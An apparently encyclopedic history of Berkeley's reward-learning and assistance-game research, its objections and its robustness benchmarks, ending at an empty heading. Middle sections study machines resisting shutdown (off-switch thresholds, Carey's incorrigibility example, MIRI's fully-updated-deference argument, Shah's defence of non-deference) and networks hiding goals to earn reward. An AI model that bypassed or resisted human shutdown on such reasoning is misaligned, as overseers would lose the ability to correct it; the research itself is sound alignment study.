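# Berkeley AI Research (BAIR) and its influence on AI alignment research

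## How Berkeley made reward learning an academic subject, 2000 to 2019

Berkeley AI Research (BAIR) is the artificial intelligence laboratory of the University of California, Berkeley. Its members work on computer vision, robotics, language and machine learning, and much of their work has no particular connection with safety. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded in 2016, is a small part of this large laboratory. *CHAI Progress Report May 2022* (Russell, 2023) gives the centre's aim as redirecting AI research towards "provably beneficial systems". Berkeley researchers outside CHAI have also worked on safety.

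CHAI studies alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what people intend. Hadfield-Menell's Berkeley doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), distinguishes alignment failures from ordinary malfunctions. If a self-driving car crashes because it misread the road, better computer vision would help. If a recommendation system fills people's feeds with addictive or extremist material because its designers told it to maximise engagement, the system is achieving its objective, but the objective is wrong. Better software would do more harm, because it would more efficiently exploit the gap between engagement and what users value.

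Engineers often define a learning system's task with a reward function, a numerical score that the system is built to maximise. Good reward functions are hard to write. In an example from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt earns the most reward by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again indefinitely. In reward learning, the system instead infers the reward function from people's behaviour, choices or corrections.

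### From behaviour to reward

In 1998 Russell posed the problem of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour, according to LessWrong's entry on the problem. Two years later, *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) supplied the first algorithms. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes that the observed behaviour is optimal and looks for a reward function that would make it so. Many reward functions would, a problem Ng and Russell called degeneracy. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. To choose among the rewards that fit, they preferred one under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by a wide margin. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds such a reward efficiently, but nothing guarantees that it is the one the person actually has.

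The next well-known step was *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng at Stanford. It gave an algorithm for learning a task from an expert whose reward is a weighted sum of known features. Abbeel and Ng used driving as their example because most people can drive, but few could write down exactly how they weigh speed against comfort and risk. Abbeel later joined the Berkeley faculty. By the mid-2010s, IRL was an established technique in robotics, and most of its users were trying to get robots to do things and weren't thinking about AI risk.

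### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) applied inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to alignment. It started from two faults in IRL. The first is that a robot that watches someone make coffee in the morning, infers the person's reward function and adopts it will try to get coffee for itself. Having the robot maximise the person's reward instead fixes this easily. The second fault, which is harder to fix, is that IRL treats the person as acting alone. It assumes they will make coffee efficiently, but someone who knows that a robot is learning from them will slow down, explain, and show it where the spare coffee is.

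Their replacement, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), is the simplest case of an assistance game, a model in which a human and a machine share a goal that the machine has to learn from the human. CIRL has two players, a human H and a robot R, and these parts:

- a set of world states S, with a rule T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) for the probability of each next state once both players have acted;
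- a set of actions Aᴴ for the human and a separate set Aᴿ for the robot;
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, and a single reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) that pays both players the same amount;
- a starting distribution P₀ over states and parameters, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later reward counts.

The first state and the parameter θ are drawn at random from P₀. Only the human sees θ, but both players know the distribution it came from. At every step, both players see the state, act, see each other's action and receive the same reward. Because they share the reward, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, so the rules don't need to specify either behavior.

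Cooperative games in which each player holds private information are, in general, very hard to solve. CIRL is easier because the only private information is θ, which the human learns once, at the start. The game can be treated as a problem for a single coordinator who sees only what both players see and, at each step, gives the robot an action and the human a rule of the form "if θ is this, do that". The coordinator faces a planning problem under partial information (a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP) whose hidden state consists only of the world state and θ. The robot can therefore play optimally while tracking only the current world state and its own probability distribution over θ.

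The number of rules the coordinator must consider at each step grows exponentially with the number of possible values of θ. With three human actions and ten values, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, rules. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the human knows everything relevant. It also dropped the requirement that the human be perfectly rational. Larger games became solvable, though they were still far smaller than a real household would require.

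The 2016 paper uses a small example about office supplies to show why simply demonstrating the task can be a poor strategy for the human. The human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. The straightforward demonstration is two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects straightforward demonstrations infers that θ is below one half, guesses 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 1.00, a loss of 0.02. But the robot then infers that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

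Two staples followed by ninety are worth 92(1 − θ), and one of each followed by fifty of each is worth 51, so the human should choose the mixed demonstration whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55. An "expert" in the IRL sense would choose it only when θ is exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared the two kinds of demonstration on a grid-navigation task with 500 randomly drawn rewards, and demonstrations designed to teach beat expert ones on every measure they used. The human in those runs was a program, so the result shows what people would gain by teaching but not whether they do it.

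The idea of an assistant that does not know the goal predates the Berkeley paper. Alan Fern, Sriraam Natarajan, Kshitij Judah and Prasad Tadepalli published a "hidden-goal" model of assistance in 2014, which the Berkeley paper credits and describes as a special case of its own model. In Fern's model, the human is part of the environment, something for the assistant to predict. The Berkeley group improved on this model by making the human a second player with choices of her own, and the result about teaching depends on that change.

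### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applied the same set-up to an old worry that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. In the game, the robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch.

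Suppose the action is worth +8 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, and the human can tell which.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +8 | −10 | 0.8 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the human | +8 | 0 | 4.8 |

Waiting beats acting by 4.0, which is the expected harm that the human prevents (0.4 × 10). The paper's main theorem generalises this. If the human is rational, the advantage of waiting over the next best option is the smaller of the expected benefit that she allows (here 4.8) and the expected harm that she blocks (here 4.0). This advantage is positive whenever the robot gives some probability to both benefit and harm. The theorem applies the familiar result that free information never hurts a decision-maker, and here the information comes from the human's decision about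 whether to switch the robot off.

Waiting helps the robot only if the human's choice carries information. If the switch went off at random half the time, waiting would be worth 0.4 and the robot would do better to act. If the human judges wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 4.8 − 8.8e, so in this example it is better than acting as long as the human errs less than about 45% of the time. The margin is this wide because the robot is so unsure. If the probability that the action is good were 0.95, acting would be worth 7.1, while waiting for someone who errs one time in ten would be worth 6.79. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. Critics later built a general objection on the fact that waiting is better only under certain conditions.

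Designers also shouldn't simply make a machine as unsure as possible to keep it safe, because a machine with no idea what people want does nothing useful for them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that their robot became less valuable once its uncertainty exceeded what the evidence warranted, and that its value fell faster the more options it had. They also acknowledged that in their game the human's decision is the only source of information about the goal. A robot with other sources might disable the off switch, consult those sources, and then decide.

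### A written reward as evidence

In practice, engineers do write down reward functions. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) examines how a robot should interpret them. In the paper's example, a designer called Alice expects her robot to encounter grass and dirt paths, so she writes a reward that favours reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot then encounters lava, which her reward does not cover, and if it takes the reward literally, it has no reason to avoid the lava.

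Inverse reward design treats the reward Alice wrote as evidence about the one she intended. It assumes that the better a reward makes the robot behave in the environment she had in mind, judged by her true standards, the more likely she was to write it. The probability of written weights w̃ given true weights w* is proportional to exp(β · w*·φ̃), where φ̃ is the average amount of each feature (grass crossed, targets reached) that the robot collects when it optimises w̃ in training, and β represents Alice's competence as a designer. Since the training environment held no lava, a true reward that punishes lava and one that ignores it explain her choice equally well. The robot therefore stays unsure about lava, and a cautious planner steers round it. The planner needs to be cautious because a robot that maximised the average of the candidate rewards could still drive through the lava. "Inverse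 Reward Design" showed the method working in a small grid world, including a version in which Alice had built no lava detector.

### An institution

The first assistance-game paper appeared in June 2016, before Berkeley had a centre for this research. Hadfield-Menell later told Daniel Filan, host of the AI-risk podcast AXRP, that part of the paper's motivation was not the kind of thing one could get through peer review in 2015.

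That August, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years to launch CHAI. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* (2016) gives field-building as the main reason. The funder expected a centre to make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps move into it, and to give those already committed more time for the work. It also expected a well-funded centre at a major university to "solidify the place of this work" within machine learning. It knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic more focused on these risks than Russell. The founding group also included Abbeel, Anca Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths from Berkeley, two professors from Cornell and two from Michigan.

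The grant averages about $1.1 million a year. Russell thought the centre could spend $1.5 to $2 million in its first year and about $7 million a year eventually. His other funding was modest and mostly committed already: roughly $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the US defence research agency DARPA, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust. Open Philanthropy saw only a 50% chance that the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year within two years and have a reasonably good reputation in the field.

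CHAI continued to rely largely on donations. Russell describes its supporters in 2023 as independent donors, and its first government-funded workshop, supported by the National Science Foundation, was not held until October 2022. In the year to April 2023, its students published 32 papers and four of them completed doctorates. By ordinary academic measures the subject was established, although it still depended on philanthropy. Open Philanthropy also funded safety work elsewhere at Berkeley, including $2,587,634 over three years for computing in Jacob Steinhardt's laboratory and $775,000 for Dragan's.

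Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) presented the argument to general readers. It rests on three principles: a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, it should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them. These principles restate the assistance game in prose, and the book uses the off-switch game as its main worked example.

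### Did Berkeley's work lead to RLHF?

People often credit Berkeley with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward learned from people's comparisons of outputs. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls RLHF the primary way of fine-tuning language models before release, and traces today's standard method to a 2017 paper. If that paper grew out of Berkeley's work on reward learning, Berkeley would have influenced nearly every chatbot in use.

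*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to learn rewards from human comparisons. Christiano and Dario Amodei list OpenAI as their affiliation, three co-authors list DeepMind, and the sixth, Tom Brown, lists only an email address. A person watches two clips of a simulated robot or a video game, each a second or two long, and chooses the better one. A neural network learns to assign rewards that predict these choices. The predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the total predicted rewards of the clips. If r₁ is 1 higher than r₂, that probability is 73%. A second network learns to act to maximise the predicted reward, and the person compares new clips of its behaviour. With 700 comparisons, the system nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on a set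 of simulated robot tasks. With 900, which took under an hour, it taught a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips, for which nobody had a reward function.

Christiano and colleagues say that their algorithm follows the basic approach of Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag, from 2012 and 2014, and that their way of collecting comparisons closely follows a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli. Fern and Tadepalli also developed the hidden-goal model with two others, so the assistance game and RLHF share a forerunner outside Berkeley. Christiano and colleagues present Ng and Russell's IRL as an alternative that does not suit behaviour people cannot demonstrate. They give a short paragraph to CIRL, the Berkeley form of the assistance game, and observe that their work could be seen as an instance of it in which the human may only state preferences.

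The 2017 system does resemble the assistance game, but only broadly. In the assistance game, the robot acts on its uncertainty about the reward and the human chooses her behaviour in order to teach. The 2017 system lacks both of these distinctive features. It trains several reward predictors and maximises their average as though it were the true reward, so the design gives it no reason to defer to anyone. It uses disagreement among the predictors only to choose which clips to show next, and on some tasks even this made performance worse.

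Paul Christiano's biography probably explains some of the confusion, because he took his doctorate at Berkeley in the same spring. His thesis, *Manipulation-resistant online learning* (Christiano, 2017), is a work of learning theory about protecting honest users of a system from manipulative ones. The theorist Umesh Vazirani chaired the committee, and nobody from CHAI's founding group sat on it. Christiano did know the Berkeley work on rewards. His *Publications* page lists a 2016 workshop paper on IRL with three Berkeley researchers, Abbeel, Chelsea Finn and Sergey Levine. In an undated Arbital post, *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, he compares his own proposal with Abbeel and Ng's algorithm and finds the correspondence "essentially perfect". Christiano therefore had contact with the Berkeley researchers and drew on IRL as they did, but there is little evidence that his work came directly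 from the assistance game.

Berkeley's clearest technical contribution to the 2017 paper was trust region policy optimization, a general reinforcement-learning algorithm that Christiano and colleagues used to train their system on the robot tasks. John Schulman, Levine, Abbeel and two others had developed it in another part of the Berkeley laboratory in 2015, in work unrelated to alignment.

People disagree about how much any one origin of RLHF mattered. In the comments under his *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano wrote that he was "pretty skeptical that no one else would do RLHF". He credited ChatGPT to a team led by Schulman, who was by then at OpenAI, and thought Schulman would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good anyway. A commenter replied that Schulman was too close to Christiano's circle for his example to settle the matter, and that an RLHF team at an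 unconnected organisation would be better evidence.

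## Objections to reward learning and the replies, 2017 to 2026

### When the machine stops deferring

In the off-switch game, a machine has less reason to defer when it is more confident. Here is the earlier example, where the action is worth +8 or −10, with a human who judges wrongly 20% of the time.

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for the human |
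|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 3.04 |
| 0.83 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.95 | 7.10 | 5.98 |

The machine does better by bypassing the human when its confidence exceeds about 83%. A more careful human raises this threshold but does not remove it. If she errs once in a hundred times, the threshold is about 99.2%.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, calculated the value of each choice for any belief the machine might hold and any pattern of human error. Their analysis implies that the machine acts without consulting the human when the benefit it expects her to block by mistake exceeds the harm it expects her to stop. Only false alarms therefore undermine deference, since a human who let some bad actions through but never blocked a good one would give the machine no reason to bypass her. *Human Control* (2023) relies on a similar condition. Its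 proof that an assistance-game machine shuts down when it should assumes, among other things, that the human never asks for shutdown needlessly.

An assistant can gain very little by asking before it acts. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives the example of an assistant, Rob, who is 90% sure that Alice would like an expensive hotel. Booking it without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. If more than about 1.2% of Alice's answers are misleading, perhaps because Rob mishears her or she is deceiving herself, Rob does better to book without asking than to follow her answer. At an error rate of 2%, he would lose nothing by hearing her answer, but he would book the room whatever she said. Whether Rob defers depends on his starting beliefs about what people want, and Neth points out that these are presumably as hard to get right as the reward function they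 replace.

Berkeley researchers held that a good assistant should sometimes disobey. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot with a correct model of the human does at least as well by inferring her preferences as by following every order, and does better if she is imperfect. In their simulations, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for her.

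"Should Robots Be Obedient?" (2017) found that a robot obeys less than it should when its model leaves out something people care about, and obeys more when the model includes irrelevant extras. The paper recommended erring towards obedience until the models improve. It also proposed treating a refusal of a person's first order as a sign that the model may be missing something, because a robot that estimates preferences in a particular way should nearly always follow that order.

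Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considered a machine that can take a safe action worth 1, or a risky one worth either 2 or −50 depending on what the human wants. In one case in ten, a programmer has flipped a sign, and the machine counts the −50 as +54. The bug and the bad outcome coincide 5% of the time, and then the machine takes the risky action whatever anyone tells it. Those cases contribute an expected loss of 2.5, which is more than the human can gain from the rest. Letting her issue a shutdown instruction changes nothing, because the faulty machine treats the instruction as more evidence about her preferences and uses it in the same faulty calculation.

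If the programmers hard-code obedience to the instruction, the human can get 0.9 on average. But the machine will prevent her from giving the instruction if it can avoid the situation in which she could give it. Carey concluded that designers need a small shutdown module that is simple enough to verify and works even when the rest of the program is wrong. He thought such a module could probably fit inside the assistance-game framework, so his argument is against relying on uncertainty alone.

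### Fully updated deference

The best-known objection comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that is separate from the university and was co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky. It concerns a machine that has no bugs and learns well. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* first grants the case for deference. Suppose a machine has two equally likely theories left about what people want, and satisfying one is worthless under the other. Whichever it pursues, it can expect about half of the achievable value. If it shuts down, people will pursue what they really want, less efficiently, and might get 70%, so it should shut down.

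But the machine can instead prevent the shutdown, study people until it knows which theory is right, and then collect nearly all the value. A capable machine can foresee this while it is still uncertain, so it has a reason to resist shutdown now. Once it expects to learn nothing more, it averages over the theories it still considers possible and behaves as if it had a fixed reward function. People need to stop it only if its way of learning leads to a wrong goal, and in that case it resists correction just as a machine with a wrong fixed reward would.

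Russell and Yudkowsky argued about this in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. Russell replied that the machine would start with a broad range of possibilities and narrow it gradually, asking permission and acting cautiously in the meantime. He said it could become certain of something terrible only if its designers had ruled out every alternative at the start. Even if its final model were 0.1% off, he argued, people would still get at least 99.9% of the value, probably far more than they could manage unaided.

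Yudkowsky answered that the machine need not become certain, because it stops investigating once the expected benefit of more evidence no longer justifies gathering it. He believes any learning rule people currently know how to write down would by then have settled far from human values.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the crux is whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that no evidence would correct. Russell's argument works unless this could happen, in which case Yudkowsky's does. Russell's figure of 99.9% does not settle the question, because it depends on the assumption that a small error in the model loses only a little value.

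Rohin Shah, a former CHAI student, does not think it is a fault in itself for a machine to stop deferring to humans. He compares the situation to a toddler who, in a rage, wishes its parents dead, a wish that good parents would not grant. He also expects a correctly designed machine to keep learning for a very long time. It would have billions of years ahead of it, so spending a thousand of them to learn one more fact about human preferences would be worthwhile if that fact had better than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of the future. Shah concedes that the design may leave little room for error, since a slightly wrong account of how behaviour reflects preferences might be enough to cause disaster.

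### What behaviour leaves open

To infer what someone wants from her actions, a machine needs a model of how she acts on her wants, including the mistakes she makes. For example, a man who loses at chess may have tried to win and played badly, or he may have lost on purpose.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, made this precise. They call the process that turns a reward function R into behaviour π a planner, p, so that p(R) = π. Suppose the machine knows π perfectly. It still has to split π into a planner and a reward, and absurd splits fit just as well as sensible ones:

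- The person wants nothing. Her reward is zero everywhere, and her planner produces π regardless.
- She is perfectly rational and wants exactly what she does. Each action she takes earns 1, every other action earns 0, and her planner picks the highest.
- She is perfectly irrational and hates everything she does. Each action she takes earns −1, every other action earns 0, and her planner picks the lowest.

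When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given split. They showed that, in any reasonable programming language, the absurd splits are close to the shortest possible, because each needs little more than a description of the behaviour. They argued, but did not prove, that a sensible split has to contain extra information, such as how much an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for wine, and why it sways them more for chocolate.

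Favouring simple explanations of a person's behaviour is not even enough to distinguish their preferences from the opposite preferences, because reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length. This is worse than the ambiguity that Ng and Russell found in 2000. Watching a rational person in enough different environments can resolve much of that earlier ambiguity, but may not help with this one.

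Armstrong and Mindermann left open the possibility that machines could infer human preferences. People can tell what others want fairly well, so they must share assumptions about what counts as reasonable. A machine would need some of these assumptions built in, because it cannot learn them from observation alone.

The Berkeley paper *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) describes a system that learns from data how a person plans, instead of assuming a particular bias. This could work better than starting from a wrong assumption. But the system had to use an approximate, trainable planner in place of an exact one, and it lost far more accuracy from that change than it gained from learning.

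In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts, Russell and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly what several kinds of data can reveal about a reward function, given unlimited data and a correct account of how people produce it. Even then, more than one reward function may fit the data. This ambiguity is usually harmless if the machine will act in the environment where it learned, because every reward function that fits leads to the same best behaviour.

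A reward function learned in one environment may be wrong in another. Suppose that in training an action leads to outcome A half the time and outcome B half the time. A reward of 10 for A and 0 for B gives the action an average of 5, and so does a reward of 0 for A and 10 for B. Watching someone choose the action, however often, cannot distinguish the two. But if the action always leads to A once the machine is in use, it is worth 10 under the first reward function and 0 under the second. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that wherever the new environment behaves differently from the old one, a reward learned from such data may take any value. The result requires rewards that vary with the outcome as well as the action.

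If a person compares pairs of short stretches of behaviour many times, and makes more mistakes when the two are close in value, her error rate shows how strongly she prefers one to the other. Comparisons without errors would reveal only the order. But inferring the strength of a preference from errors works only if her mistakes follow the assumed pattern, which real mistakes seldom do exactly.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that very mild errors in the assumed link between preferences and behaviour can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that no realistic model of that link will be entirely free of error.

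These results favour Yudkowsky on his main disagreement with Russell. A machine can learn from unlimited evidence and still be wrong, even if its designers made no mistake as obvious as ruling out all but three colours of paperclip. However, the results do not show that likely errors would be catastrophic, and they mostly concern machines that learn from one kind of evidence. Shah points out that a realistic system would also learn from what people say, and that there is plenty of evidence that people do not want to be murdered.

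### Getting it into a neural network

Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, thinks that Russell's proposal almost entirely misses the core problems on any realistic path to advanced AI. In his view, writing a rule that leads a machine to a good goal only restates the original problem of writing down a good goal, and the machine's uncertainty is a distraction. He dropped assistance games from his course on alignment.

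Russell had already answered a version of this complaint in Astral Codex Ten. He argued that someone who cannot work out the square root of a trillion-digit number in their head can still write down a method for finding it and prove that the method works, and nobody would call that mere postponement. Yudkowsky agreed that this was a kind of progress, since a rule for learning human values is almost certainly simpler than the values themselves. However, nobody has an equivalent proof that such a rule would work.

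Shah's criticism is milder and more specific. He thinks assistance games address the question of what an AI system should do well, but he considers the question of how to make it do that more pressing. Engineers adjust a neural network until its outputs score well on training examples, rather than writing its reasoning themselves. Many different internal procedures could produce the same scores, and some of them might not track uncertainty about what people want. Shah notes that today's chatbots behave much like the assistants Berkeley described, which he counts as a successful prediction, but he doubts that the work on assistance games did much to bring them about.

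Russell replied in 2022 that this difficulty applies only to systems built purely by deep learning. The game-playing program AlphaZero combines a trained network with an old-fashioned search through possible moves, and future systems might also have parts that engineers can program directly. Yudkowsky granted the point for games, where programmers can state the goal exactly, but did not think it carried over to goals in the outside world. Programmers can reward a system for what a webcam shows, but they do not know how to direct it at the actual paperclips in front of the camera.

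The deeper problem is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system trained on a correct reward pursues an unintended goal in new situations. In a 2022 experiment, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a network on a platform game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the network often ignored it and kept running to the right. The reward had been correct throughout, but "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same score in training. Better reward learning would not have prevented this, and the same could happen to a network trained to play an assistance game. It might learn to defer in training, but not for the intended reason.

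Berkeley researchers have helped develop this criticism. Ngo wrote *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) with Lawrence Chan, then a CHAI student, and Sören Mindermann. The paper argues that networks could acquire unintended goals and hide them to earn reward.

### People without a utility function

Reward learning assumes that each person has consistent preferences to find. Scott Alexander doubts this in Astral Codex Ten. He argues that people want things whose consequences they reject, and approve of something under one name while opposing it under another. He admits that on his worst days he has wished the world did not exist. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of survey questions can change what people report about their own values. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a related objection to any method that directs a machine at a formal statement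 of value, because human values are plural and do not all fit on one scale.

Russell replies that he never proposed one universal set of values. This addresses disagreement between people, since a machine could learn what each person wants separately, although it would still have to decide whose wishes prevail when they conflict. Conflict within one person remains a problem, which Russell recognised in *Human Compatible*. He asks there whether a machine should serve the self that lives through an experience or the self that remembers it, and what it should do about preferences that will change. A machine could try to learn which changes in themselves people would accept, but it would have to infer this from the same inconsistent people.

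### Larger assistance games

For years, critics also made the more practical objection that assistance games worked only in toy problems. Cassidy Laidlaw, Eli Bronstein and colleagues at Berkeley, including Russell and Dragan, answered it in *AssistanceZero* (2025). They built a game in Minecraft in which a person constructs a building and an assistant helps without knowing the plan. The game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, so the assistant cannot consider them one by one. Their method extends AlphaZero with a network that predicts what the person will do next and which actions will earn reward. The assistant uses these predictions to plan despite its uncertainty. The assistant outperformed those trained by standard reinforcement learning or by imitating human players, and in a study with people it reduced the number of actions they needed to finish their buildings.

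This is good evidence that the computation can scale, but weaker evidence on the objections above. Every goal in the game is a building, so the assistant can always represent the right one. Much of the disagreement between Russell and Yudkowsky is about whether that would hold outside a game. Helping to build a house also does not test whether a capable machine would accept being switched off.

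## Robustness tests and benchmarks from Berkeley, 2018 to 2026

While CHAI researchers worked on what goals a machine should have, another group at Berkeley measured how trained networks fail. Dan Hendrycks, then a doctoral student, led most of this work, usually with professors Jacob Steinhardt and Dawn Song. They began with robustness, a system's ability to keep performing well when its inputs are corrupted, unfamiliar or chosen by an opponent.

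Robustness has an obvious practical use, since a self-driving car has to recognise pedestrians in fog. It also matters, less obviously, for reward learning. A learned reward function is usually a neural network, and a system that maximises it will favour whatever scores highly, including things whose high scores are errors. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) lists this argument alongside two replies. One is that poor robustness keeps self-driving cars off most roads, so fixing it is ordinary product development. The other is that a superintelligent machine would not fall for trivial tricks. Ren and colleagues distrust arguments of this kind on either side and think researchers should rely on measurement instead.

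### Damaged and awkward pictures

In 2018 Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University released a first version of ImageNet-C. It builds on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used to compare image classifiers. The final version, described in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), damages ImageNet's pictures in 15 ways, including noise, blur, snow, fog and heavy compression. Each is applied at five levels of severity, which makes 75 altered versions of every picture. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on these pictures, because the benchmark tests how well a network handles kinds of damage that were absent from its training data.

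Some kinds of damage are harder to see through than others, so the score compares each network with AlexNet, an older one. For a network f and a corruption c, the corruption error is

CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

where E₁ to E₅ are the network's error rates at the five levels and A₁ to A₅ are AlexNet's. The average over all 15 corruptions is the network's overall score, and lower is better.

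A network can do well on this score just by being more accurate overall. If AlexNet mislabels 80% of foggy pictures on average and a newer network mislabels 61%, the newer one has a corruption error of about 76%. But if the two mislabel 44% and 24% of clean pictures, fog adds 36 percentage points to AlexNet's error rate and 37 to the newer network's, so the newer network is no better at withstanding fog. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore defined a second score that counts only the increase in errors. They found much the same pattern in real networks. ResNet-50 had an overall corruption error of 76.7%, but by the second score there had been almost no progress since AlexNet.

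*Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs that a standard classifier got wrong. A different classifier got about 2% of them right, while people got about 90% right. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) introduced ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 cartoons and other artistic renditions of 200 kinds of object.

### ETHICS, MMLU and MATH

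Hendrycks, Steinhardt, Song and others next wrote three tests for language models. All three were led from Berkeley, with some co-authors elsewhere.

| Test | What it asks | Size | Best score at release | Human scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS (2020) | Whether everyday actions, excuses and claims fit common moral judgements | Over 130,000 examples | 71.0%, or 47.9% on a harder set | 93.9% (Indian annotators, one part only) |
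| MMLU (2020) | Multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects | 15,908 questions | 48.9% | 34.5% (online workers), about 89.8% (experts, estimated) |
| MATH (2021) | Problems from school mathematics competitions | 12,500 problems | 6.9% | 40% to 90% (six students) |

ETHICS has the closest connection to alignment. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) presented it as an alternative to inverse reinforcement learning. A model could learn widely shared values from text instead of working out one person's preferences from their behaviour. The test's five parts cover justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday moral intuition. It leaves out real dilemmas and keeps cases on which people agree. For example, they agree that taking a penny from the street is usually fine but taking cash from a lost wallet is not.

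The early models had learned some of this, but unevenly. Hendrycks and colleagues trained one model to rate how pleasant situations are, and it rated winning $100,000 above winning $101,000, and "Everyone on Earth died" above a severe car accident. They acknowledged that the examples came from English speakers in three countries.

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice test covering subjects from elementary mathematics to professional law, on which random guessing scores 25%. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) reported 43.9% for GPT-3, then the largest model they could test, and slightly more for a smaller model trained in question answering. GPT-3 did worst on calculation and was also weak on law and morality. Its confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy, and in some subjects the averages differed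 by 24 percentage points. By mid-2024 OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced scores of 88.7% for their leading models, close to the estimated accuracy of human experts, and the test was no longer useful for comparing the best models.

MATH was much harder at first. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues got their best result from GPT-2 with extra mathematical training, while GPT-3, more than a hundred times larger, scored 5.2%. Asking models to write out their steps before answering made them less accurate. Hendrycks and colleagues extrapolated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%, and concluded that progress would require new algorithms. Google's Minerva passed 50% the following year with 540 billion parameters, after training on extensive mathematical text. By late 2024, OpenAI's o1, which reasons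 at length before it answers, scored about 95%, so the benchmark was of little use for comparing later models.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

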